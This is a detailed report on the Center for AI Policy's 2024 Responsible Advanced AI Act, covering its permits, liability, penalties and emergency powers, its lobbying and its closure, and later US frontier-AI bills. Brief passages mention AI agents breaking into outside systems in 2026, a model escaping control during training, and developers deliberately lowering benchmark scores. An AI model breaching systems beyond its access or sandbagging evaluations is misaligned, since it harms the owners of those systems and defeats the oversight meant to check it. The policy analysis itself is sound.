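# The Center for AI Policy in 2024: the Responsible Advanced AI Act and its lobbying of Congress

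## The organisation and the origin of its bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, DC, that urged the United States Congress to pass binding safety law for the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. It operated from June 2023 to June 2025 and never had more than ten full-time employees. It focused on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons built with AI help or systems that escape human control. It is best known for the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA), a complete draft bill that it released in April 2024 but that no member of Congress ever introduced. RAAIA would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA), to license "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. It would also have imposed strict liability for severe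 harms and established emergency powers.

CAIP's 2024 work stands out because the group wrote out the definitions, permit procedure and penalties of a proposed federal law. Two groups of US senators published frameworks for governing frontier AI in 2023 and 2024, but one was a single page long and the other two. In *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, CAIP's staff called the draft the group's biggest accomplishment so far. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, said in May 2025 that neither Congress nor any other organisation had matched it. That was roughly right at the time, if one counts only federal bills that deal with both AI escaping control and people misusing it, but it is now out of date. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion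 draft in June 2026. Their draft relies on voluntary standards, whereas CAIP wanted compulsory permits.

### What kind of group CAIP was

CAIP was a 501(c)(4), the US tax status for "social welfare" organisations. Think tanks and research institutes are usually 501(c)(3) charities, which may spend only a limited part of their effort on lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without limit and may do some election work, as long as this is not its main activity. CAIP did both, employing registered lobbyists and endorsing two candidates for Congress in 2024.

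Donations to the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) were not tax-deductible, as its donation page warned, and many foundations and corporate matching schemes cannot give to this type of organisation. Green-Lowe estimated that a charity could lawfully have paid for about 40 percent of CAIP's work. He was setting up a companion charity to do so when CAIP ran out of money.

### Why Congress, and why a finished text

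CAIP focused on Congress rather than state legislatures, the White House or the companies themselves because, Green-Lowe argued, decisions made by the others would not last. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day. Voluntary commitments fail if a single developer stays out or changes its mind. As an example, he cited OpenAI's promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, which he said the company had broken without financial consequence.

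State law binds companies more firmly, but Congress can override it. Federal politicians can also pressure a governor, as members of California's congressional delegation did over SB 1047, the state's frontier AI safety bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Green-Lowe also noted that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the whole Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million. Axios reported that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which supports his worry about federal override.

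CAIP favoured legislation because Congress seldom repeals its own laws. The main objection to this strategy is that a badly designed regime would be just as hard to remove. One former CAIP staff member answered that critics could ask for an expiry date or periodic reauthorisation. That is a fair reply to the objection, but it does not address the slowness of Congress, which Green-Lowe conceded. He did not expect a bill to pass in any particular year, but he expected that a disaster or near miss would one day make legislators want to act quickly, as they did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001 and the Dodd–Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. He said a smaller opportunity of this kind had already been missed in spring 2023, when public warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman alarmed Congress, but the people most worried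 about AI had no concrete law to propose.

The Center for AI Policy therefore wrote model legislation, a complete bill text that an outside group drafts for legislators to adopt or borrow from. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but anyone can draft one, and trade associations and campaign groups often do. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, far too little to turn a research paper into statutory language. A legislator who receives a finished text can introduce it whole, copy one section into another bill, or use it to find out what they disagree with.

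The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) expected offices to use its bill piecemeal. On its web page for the bill, *Model Legislation* (2024), CAIP invited them to take "part or all" of the text and offered help in adapting portions of it. The draft came with a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer. For the 2025 revision, called RAIA, the page also included a cost estimate and a policy brief explaining the reasoning.

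### Staff, money and closure

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. Its founding announcement that August named Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer, among others on the team. Larsen had been a technical AI safety researcher. Green-Lowe was a lawyer who had litigated product-safety cases and advised homeless shelters on federal regulation. CAIP wrote that it aimed to build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. It argued that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and could do so only if they already knew where the computing hardware was and had the authority to shut a project down. CAIP also promised to tell policymakers explicitly that the risk of human extinction was its motive, while many groups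 with the same worry preferred to build influence first.

CAIP made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the founding team left soon afterwards. Larsen left in spring 2024. Green-Lowe, by then executive director, continued to write and edit the bill while also managing, recruiting and, until October 2024, fundraising. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, and doubted that such a weak organisation could succeed in the short time he thought was left before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP would most likely fail, but thought the stakes justified trying. The later hires knew Capitol Hill much better. Kate Forscey had advised Representative Anna Eshoo on technology, and Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to Representative John Mica. CAIP did not reach its full staff of ten until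 January 2025, and averaged about six over its life.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) got its first money from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. On its funding page, CAIP described its main supporters as individuals, several of whom had made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds, but did not name them. It took no money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended grant of $288,000 from Tallinn to CAIP.

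In 2024 money seemed easy to find. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after one half-hour call, and Green-Lowe thought hiring was the bottleneck. In 2025 income fell by more than half, and by May CAIP had about $150,000 in the bank and costs of $133,000 a month. It stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve for confidential reviews of bills and for a network of grassroots volunteers. CAIP said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart.

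People close to CAIP give two explanations for the closure. The first is that CAIP made mistakes. It hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. It also had no settled direction, so staff worked towards different ideas of the mission, which contributed to the early loss of two founding members. The second explanation is that the funders were at fault. Charitable money for AI safety goes overwhelmingly to research; the former staff member quoted above put the share for direct advocacy at under 3 percent, a rough guess with a plausible range of 1 to 15. Grant-makers worried that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or exhaust the patience of congressional offices. Green-Lowe said that none of the funders who turned him down had offered a specific criticism, and he suspected that they had read too much into Larsen's departure.

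In the same 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another group that lobbied Congress. That was more than five times CAIP's sum. Some funders were evidently willing to pay for lobbying but preferred other lobbyists, so a general distaste for advocacy cannot fully explain funders' decisions about CAIP. The former staff member at first blamed the funders, but gave more weight to CAIP's own errors after talking to people who knew how the decisions were made. The funders have not published their reasons, and they have little incentive to criticise a struggling group in public, so their silence is weak evidence for either account.

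### Washington before the release

When CAIP was drafting its bill, the main federal measure on AI was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the government, but it did not require them to ask permission. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The closest proposal to CAIP's in Congress was a one-page framework that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published in September 2023. It called for an independent body to license advanced AI and for companies to be legally accountable for harm, which are two of the main elements of RAAIA. But it did not specify which systems would need a licence, what an applicant would have to show, or who would decide. The two senators did not turn it into a bill while CAIP was active. They later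 introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Hawley called that bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King issued a separate two-page framework in April 2024, the same month CAIP released its proposal. They turned it into a bill that December, but the bill covered only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction.

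Outside Congress, new groups were arriving fast. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) linked most of them to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had made preventing AI catastrophe one of its priorities. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The groups mostly published research or placed fellows in government offices.

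In February 2024, Borderlon reported in Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIP and the similarly named Center for AI Safety had both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Critics told Politico that talk of extinction was a smokescreen that drew attention away from present harms such as job losses and discrimination. They also said that the rules these groups wanted would benefit established AI companies by keeping smaller firms out of the market, and that people close to those companies had paid for the campaign.

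Part of this charge does not fit CAIP well. CAIP was asking for a licensing agency with power to halt the leading companies' projects, whereas critics, as Borderlon described them, saw the campaign as a way to head off regulation. CAIP did have an indirect funding link to the industry. It refused money from AI companies, but Tallinn, whose money helped to start it, was an early investor in Anthropic, a leading developer. The point about smaller firms is harder to dismiss, because any permit system costs a newcomer proportionately more than a large company, whatever its sponsors intend.

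Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying disclosures, puts the Center for AI Policy's (CAIP's) total lobbying spending from December 2023 to early 2025 at $483,720, all of it for in-house staff. Meta spent about that much on lobbying in an average week of 2024. Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* reported that corporations and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the people who lobbied on AI in 2023. CAIP cited this imbalance in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* as its own answer to the question of who was buying influence.

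### From first outline to public release

CAIP proposed the main parts of RAAIA before it drafted the bill. By August 2023 it was already calling for a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and hold emergency powers, along with strict liability for extreme harms. Its hiring notice that October repeated the licensing and liability proposals. Over the following months, the group turned these proposals into statutory language.

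CAIP first put that language online on 11 March 2024, timing it to coincide with Gladstone AI's release of a 284-page action plan on AI risk the same day. The US State Department had commissioned the plan from Gladstone, a small consultancy. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) page presented the bill as the counterpart of "Line of Effort 4", the part of the plan on putting safeguards into law. CAIP praised the plan but said it did not agree with every suggestion in it.

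The connection associated an unknown group's draft with a government-funded plan, but also with an argument about money. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reported that the plan had cost $250,000. It also reported that Mark Beall, one of the plan's three co-authors, had just left Gladstone to run what he believed was the first AI safety super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PAC launched on the day the plan came out. In April, CAIP put up a new page for the bill that kept most of the March introduction but left out Gladstone.

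CAIP formally launched the bill on 9 April. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe called it "a safety net for the digital age" and argued that private companies lacked the incentives to deal with the risk fully on their own. CAIP had by then held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill but still had no sponsor. Advocates normally find a sponsor first and announce the bill together, because this shows that a legislator takes the idea seriously. At least one sympathetic observer feared that a sweeping bill with no visible supporters would make AI safety look like a fringe cause, but also thought it honest of CAIP to publish exactly what it wanted. Publishing without a sponsor was less risky for CAIP than for most groups, because it intended the text to be ready for a crisis and to supply provisions for other bills.

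The bill drew hostile reactions at once. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "outlandish" and unconstitutional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz learned of the bill from Duffield's remark. He took the remark for the kind of alarm that Cato raises over every bill, and read the text clause by clause. In *RTFB*, he objected to much of it, above all the discretion the new agency would have over permits. He also wrote that the criteria for judging a developer's safety plan were "thought out well enough that we can talk details".

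## How the bill would classify and license AI systems

RAAIA sorted AI systems into four "concern tiers" according to how dangerous they were likely to be. Most developers would have been in the lowest tier, which carried no duties. Those in the next tier would have had to register their training plans and test their models every month. Above that, developers of the most advanced systems would have needed separate government permits to assemble hardware, train a model, hold its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and release it to users.

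### The four tiers

The bill targeted what it called "major security risks", and its examples included bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents. Nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will have dangerous abilities, so the bill used training compute as a first test. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

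| Concern tier | Definition | Initial test | Developer's duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | No capability likely to pose a major security risk | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium | A small chance of acquiring such a capability | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting a higher tier's criteria | Register the training plan, test monthly |
| High | At least one such capability, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | 80% on any listed benchmark | Obtain four permits |
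| Extremely high | FAISA to define within 12 months | None yet | FAISA to set deployment rules within 30 months |

The developer of a medium-concern system would have had to register before training. The registration would have covered who was training the system, the most compute they would use, the system's purpose, the location (including any cloud services) and its final scores on benchmarks that the agency chose. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for scores before training starts. The drafters may have wanted predicted scores, since the bill elsewhere gave credit to developers who could forecast their models' abilities.

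If a system used enough compute to require monitoring, its developer would have to test it every month during training. If the system reached 80 percent on any listed benchmark, it would count as high-concern and need a permit, and the developer would have to stop training and report to FAISA.

### The four permits

Each permit was narrow. A hardware permit covered one collection of machines, and a training permit covered one system with the features its developer had declared. A weights permit covered one set of weights, and a deployment permit covered the final version of a model for a specific set of users. Any substantial change required a new application, although a grandfather clause protected systems that already existed.

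Mowshowitz agreed that these steps carry different risks, but he could not work out what counted as a new "feature". He asked Google's Gemini model, whose answer included customised chatbots built on a model and perhaps a new button for clearing the chat history. The answer excluded improvements in a model's speed or efficiency, which Mowshowitz considered more relevant to safety.

FAISA would have scored each application on criteria that it had to update at least once a year. The bill listed what the agency should consider:

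- For hardware, the applicant's checks on its customers, its cybersecurity and its protection against physical theft.
- For training, the maximum capabilities the developer intended and its reasons for thinking them safe, along with a theory predicting how those capabilities would develop. The applicant also needed a plan for what to do if the model departed from the prediction, up to halting the run and telling the government. Other items were a fixed compute budget and timetable, detection of unauthorised access, and protection against the model escaping during training.
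- For model weights, knowledge of customers' real identities, protection against theft, limits on access by people without permits, and how dangerous the weights were.
- For deployment, evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" (reliably doing what its developers intend), and plans for tracing its use, monitoring it and shutting it down. The developer also had to prevent use in places without adequate AI safety law and stop later modifications from adding risk. FAISA would then weigh the danger that the system could advance AI itself, spread on its own or help with something like a bioweapon.

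Some factors would apply more generally, such as liability insurance, incident reporting and a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". FAISA could also require outside audits, penetration testing, compute limits or watermarks, and would have to explain why it left out any listed precaution.

The bill did not set a passing score. Mowshowitz thought the criteria "a great start" but disliked the idea of adding them up. A company could spend heavily on preparing a training run, do as well as it could on every criterion, and still not know what would determine the decision. He wanted many of the training criteria to be fixed requirements. That seems right for protection against escape, because a good score on insurance should not make up for poor protection.

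The bill had a fast track, with a form of less than two pages, for low-risk uses such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that the list classified systems by their purpose, when the danger depends on what they can do. Jules Robins, who also read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, gave the example of a system for predicting supply and demand. The best way to predict them may be to forecast the whole world economy and climate, so a developer could train a very broad system for a narrow purpose.

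The fast track also explains a public dispute about weather models. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that the bill would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". CAIP's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. On Mowshowitz's reading, a weather model in the high tier would still have needed the short form. Chilson greatly overstated the burden, but Green-Lowe went too far in calling weather models exempt.

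### Review panels and hardware tracking

The President would have appointed FAISA's head, the Administrator, with the Senate's consent. The Administrator would have appointed "AI Judges", who would have been human. Three judges, picked at random, would have reviewed each application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges would have had 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions, though the bill allowed for the possibility that FAISA would lack the capacity to meet this deadline.

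A company refused a licence could go to a fixed appeal board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because criminal courts give defendants several chances to avoid the worst mistake of punishing an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model. He would have preferred easier requirements and fewer attempts to meet them. Robins was happier with the structure, because it tended to settle disagreements in favour of refusal and gave a second official the legal standing to challenge an Administrator who was not cautious enough.

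The bill created a registry of high-performance AI chips to help the agency find people who had not applied for a permit. According to Reason, anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the required form would have committed a crime. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to be more specific about which chips counted. Robins raised a deeper problem, citing a recent Google paper which suggested that developers might train a frontier model on scattered machines, without gathering specialised chips in one place. Mowshowitz expected this method to remain too inefficient for dangerous models for some time. If it became practical, a registry could still show who owned each chip, but it would be much less useful for detecting a training run.

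The extremely high tier was the least finished part of the bill. FAISA was to define it by considering whether a system's architecture was fundamentally safe and whether its developer had a mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned. It would also consider whether the system was "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction, to replicate on its own, or to speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz thought practically no system powerful enough for this tier could meet these criteria. He read the provision as a ban on deployment until safety methods improved, and complained that the bill left the agency to decide where the ban began.

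### Llama 3 as a worked example

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, nine days after CAIP launched the bill. Meta published the weights of two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and said it had trained them on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Two come from running the model forward to make a prediction, and about four from working out how to adjust the parameters.

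For the 70B model this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the bill's threshold. The 8B model comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Meta gave 15 trillion tokens as a minimum, so the true figures are somewhat higher, but the 8B model would have needed about 21 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Meta could have trained and published the 8B model without reporting anything to FAISA.

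If the Act had been in force before Meta began training the 70B model, the grandfather clause would not have applied, and Meta would have registered the model and tested it each month. Its classification would have depended partly on which benchmarks were listed. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, Meta reported 79.5 percent for the base model and 82 percent for the version tuned to follow instructions. If MMLU was listed, the model would have become high-concern only during tuning, at the end of training. If MMLU was not listed and no other listed benchmark made the model high-concern, Meta could have published it without a permit unless FAISA judged it to be "very near the frontier".

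As a high-concern developer, Meta would have needed all four permits. If it could apply for them together and FAISA used its full 60 days, the delay would have been about two months. If it had to apply for them one at a time, the delay could have been eight months. The hardware and training permits look manageable for a company of Meta's size, but the weights and deployment permits do not, because Meta wanted to let anyone download the model.

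### Open weights

Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for deployment and concluded that a model with open weights would completely fail five of them. Its developer cannot trace copies, keep them out of particular countries, prevent modifications or shut the model down. The developer also cannot promise that the model will stay aligned, because users can train the alignment away.

The bill barred "automatic determinations" against open models and required FAISA to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model. Mowshowitz, who favours restrictions on open models, thought this made no sense. He argued that if a model is dangerous enough to need a permit, no reasonable criteria would allow its developer to release the weights to everyone.

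Chilson criticized the bill from the other side, writing that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe said it was false that the bill would force all open-source projects to do this, and pointed out that they would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly. He was right that the requirement would not apply to all of them, because projects in the two lower tiers needed no permit. But he did not explain how an open project in the high tier could meet the criteria. It is hard to see how one could, so legislators considering this part of the bill should have expected it to end the open release of the most capable models.

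### Discretion and favouritism

FAISA could also judge an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz took this to mean that following the rules would not entitle anyone to a permit. He worried that an administration could refuse one to someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk, or shut out newcomers. Chilson said that FAISA would fund itself through fees and fines, which would give it a reason to impose them.

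The best reply also comes from Mowshowitz, who argues that a company with good lawyers can get round almost any fixed technical rule, so rules that allow no judgement of the applicant have to be much stricter for everybody. The bill also had protections against capture by industry. Senior officials could not own AI shares or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Random selection of judges would make it harder to arrange a friendly panel.

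These measures would do less to prevent political favouritism, because the President would choose the Administrator and the Administrator would choose the judges. Robins, who was enthusiastic about the bill, thought it relied heavily on senior officials believing in its purpose. A published pass mark and a shorter list of hard requirements would have reduced the problem while leaving the agency some room for judgement.

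### A new agency

Mowshowitz showed the bill to an acquaintance who had done political work outside AI. The acquaintance called it "a very good v1" but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake. An existing agency would already have managers, enforcement staff and administrative systems. Mowshowitz saw some case for a new agency, which could develop its own culture, move quickly and attract better people. The bill would have let FAISA hire faster than usual and pay up to 150 percent of the normal base rate for many posts.

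Later federal proposals have mostly placed AI oversight in existing departments. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which puts its programme in the Department of Energy, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But using an existing department does not guarantee capacity, and an office's funding and hiring powers probably matter more than which department houses it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of a 2026 bill that relies on the Department of Commerce, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" there.

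### Compute lines that date

As chips get cheaper, harmless models cross a compute threshold and their developers face pointless paperwork, while better algorithms can let dangerous models stay below it. In 2024, Mowshowitz was worried about the paperwork and thought a threshold of 10^24 FLOP was too low.

The opposite worry is also serious, because developers keep finding ways to train models to a given level of ability with less compute.

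RAAIA's benchmark test partly accounted for improving algorithms, since it measured what a model could do. But the monthly tests applied only to systems above 10^24 FLOP, so a small and very efficient model would have escaped them until FAISA lowered the threshold. The Administrator had to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz noted that the review should also have covered whether the thresholds were still necessary. Reason described a "one-way ratchet" that let the Administrator update rules but made it hard to loosen them.

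### From permits to private verifiers

A year later, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) changed the scheme. Under its 2025 bill, RAIA, independent private auditors would examine a system, and the government would review it before granting a deployment permit. This partly answers the worry about FAISA's capacity, because the agency would no longer have to do all the technical work. It also leaves the government with a veto. RAIA included an exemption for training spending below $1 billion, which would exempt almost every company. CAIP still described the result as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity.

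The main House bill moves further away from licensing. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, was the basis for a stand-alone bill on frontier systems. Obernolte introduced that bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

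*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes the bill's three levels of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when deploying it and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace* says roughly five companies are in this top group.

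RAAIA required developers of high-concern systems to get government approval before proceeding, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets them proceed unless the government blocks them. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal requires a new finding. Verifiers assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that leaves them a lot of room for judgement. Developers also choose their own verifiers. The bill's safeguards are federal licensing and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

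Its compute threshold has the opposite flaw to RAAIA's. The Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the scheme could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If training keeps getting more efficient, developers could build dangerous models below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them under the bill.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its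 sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) expects the next Congress to want tougher rules, but notes that they would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed writing several state safety laws into federal law, overriding the states and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

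## Liability, emergency powers and the bill's legality

A permit from FAISA would not have protected a developer from lawsuits. CAIP wanted companies to pay for disasters even when the government had approved their systems, because a regulator never learns everything a company knows about its own model. Liability gives the company a reason to act on what it knows.

### Who pays after a disaster

RAAIA put nearly every strong form of civil liability into one section. Mowshowitz lists the main rules:

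- Developers owed a duty of care, so a victim could sue one that had failed to take reasonable precautions.
- Developers were also strictly liable, which means a victim did not have to prove carelessness. The bill made an exception for "bona fide error".
- Liability was joint and several. If more than one party contributed to the harm, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them.
- Private victims and the government could both sue.
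- Courts could add punitive damages on top of compensation.

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that the model's misalignment was unforeseeable. The rule against the second defense is hard to reconcile with the exception for honest errors, because a developer whose model behaved in a way nobody had predicted would surely claim that exception. A court would have had to decide which rule applied.

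A hypothetical case illustrates joint and several liability. A developer sells access to a model, and a two-person company sells a plug-in that connects the model to laboratory equipment. A terrorist uses them together to make a pathogen, and the outbreak causes $2 billion in losses. Leaving the terrorist aside, a court finds the developer 30 percent responsible and the plug-in maker 70 percent, but the plug-in maker has only $5 million. If each company owed only its own share, the victims would collect $605 million. Under RAAIA, they could collect the full $2 billion from the developer, which could then try to recover some of it from the plug-in maker.

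CAIP argued that without this rule, developers could leave the riskiest work to business partners with no money. But the rule would also make a developer pay for mistakes it may have had little power to prevent, so developers would probably become choosier about who may build on their models.

Mowshowitz supported strict liability in principle, but thought RAAIA had set liability about as high as it sanely could and that compromise would be wise. CAIP did compromise in 2025 with RAIA, which kept joint and several liability and let the federal government sue on the public's behalf when a model created a major security risk. But it limited private suits to groups that had together suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages. The victims in the example could still have sued as a group, but victims of a disaster that caused $900 million in damages would have had to rely on existing law.

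The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, has since written a model bill for the states that resembles CAIP's first version. The institute's bill would make developers strictly, jointly and severally liable for catastrophic harm, and would rule out the defence that an AI model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. In its summary of the case for the bill, the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design and training. That is a good argument for strict liability, and it applies equally to disasters that cost less than $1 billion.

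Damages are least effective as a deterrent against the catastrophic harms that most worried CAIP, because no company can pay more than it owns. RAAIA would have let FAISA require liability insurance, a provision Mowshowitz welcomed. Insurers would then have had a reason to check a developer's precautions, although they too would have capped their coverage.

The AI safety laws passed since then include none of these rules. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, which covers the United States and Europe, finds that these laws give private victims no new way to sue. The risk assessments and incident reports that companies must now produce might at most serve as evidence in a case under older law.

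### Crimes and whistleblowers

RAAIA set prison terms of 10 to 25 years for its five felonies: defying an emergency order, training a model after FAISA refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, knowingly making false statements in an application, and fraudulently promising safety precautions. Mowshowitz noted that the government would mostly have to prove knowledge or intent, and guessed that this made the penalties acceptable. He agreed, though, that a decade in prison would often be too much for an engineer who ignored a condition.

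The misdemeanours carried sentences of six months to a year, plus fines. They covered using or improving a frontier model without a permit, certain reckless failures to meet requirements, and knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to avoid scrutiny was also a misdemeanour, but Mowshowitz thought it had to be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application. Lowering scores this way would also have undermined the tier system.

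The penalties gave developers with the most reason to expect a refusal the most reason not to apply for a permit. A developer who trained a model after being refused risked at least 10 years in prison, while one who never applied risked a year at most. Congress could have fixed this by making it a felony to knowingly train a high-concern model without a permit, while leaving mere use as a misdemeanour.

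According to Reason, the bill also made it a crime for agency employees to refuse "willfully and intentionally" to carry out their duties under it.

Crimes that depend on what someone knew are hard to prove without help from insiders. RAAIA protected whistleblowers who reported concerns or violations, and this was one of the few provisions that Mowshowitz endorsed without reservation. Robins, the other outside reader, found that confidentiality rules could stop FAISA's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest from acting on a concern. In May 2025, CAIP was also preparing to lobby for a separate bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

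### Emergency powers

The President could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. Mowshowitz wrote that the emergency could last up to a year and that only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, impose safety precautions, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium. The Administrator could take any other action "consistent with this statutory scheme" that seemed necessary against an imminent major security risk. Chilson wrote in his Reason article that the Administrator could also destroy hardware and software, have guards remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI and federal marshals.

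The Administrator could also act for a time without the President, but accounts differ on how long. Chilson said six months. Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Green-Lowe had edited the bill, so his figure is probably more accurate, though his letter also overstated the exemption for weather models. Neither figure conflicts with Mowshowitz's figure of one year, which applied only after the President had declared an emergency.

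CAIP was thinking of emergencies that unfold over days or weeks, such as a system escaping human control or a reckless developer trying to seize power. If a danger grows more slowly, Congress has time to pass a law, and if it grows much faster, no government response is likely to help. In between, officials without clear powers might do too little while they argue about what the law allows, or too much, such as by nationalising all advanced AI in response to a marginal threat. Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency and expected governments to abuse them. But he thought that a president facing a real AI emergency would act with or without a statute, and that it was worse for the government to do this under another name.

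Existing law gives a president uncertain authority to restrict the release of AI models. President Biden used the Defense Production Act as a basis for his executive order on AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded that the Act helps the government obtain supplies for national defence and is a poor basis for restricting model releases. The paper allowed that emergency law might permit such restrictions in a true emergency.

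Congress returned to the question in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act failed on the Senate floor in September, and California Governor Newsom ordered officials to draw up safety recommendations that included a kill switch. These proposals would require developers to maintain a way to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the government order its use.

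The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* argues that hackers would target a kill switch and might send false shutdown orders. This objection applies less to RAAIA's emergency powers, which depended mainly on legal orders and physical seizure. The think tank's other argument does apply to them. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, four days passed before OpenAI publicly connected the activity to its models. It then had to revoke credentials and rebuild infrastructure, which a shutdown order could not have done. A government also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already copied. Emergency powers are still useful when officials know which system is dangerous and who runs it, and RAAIA's registration rules would have helped them identify both.

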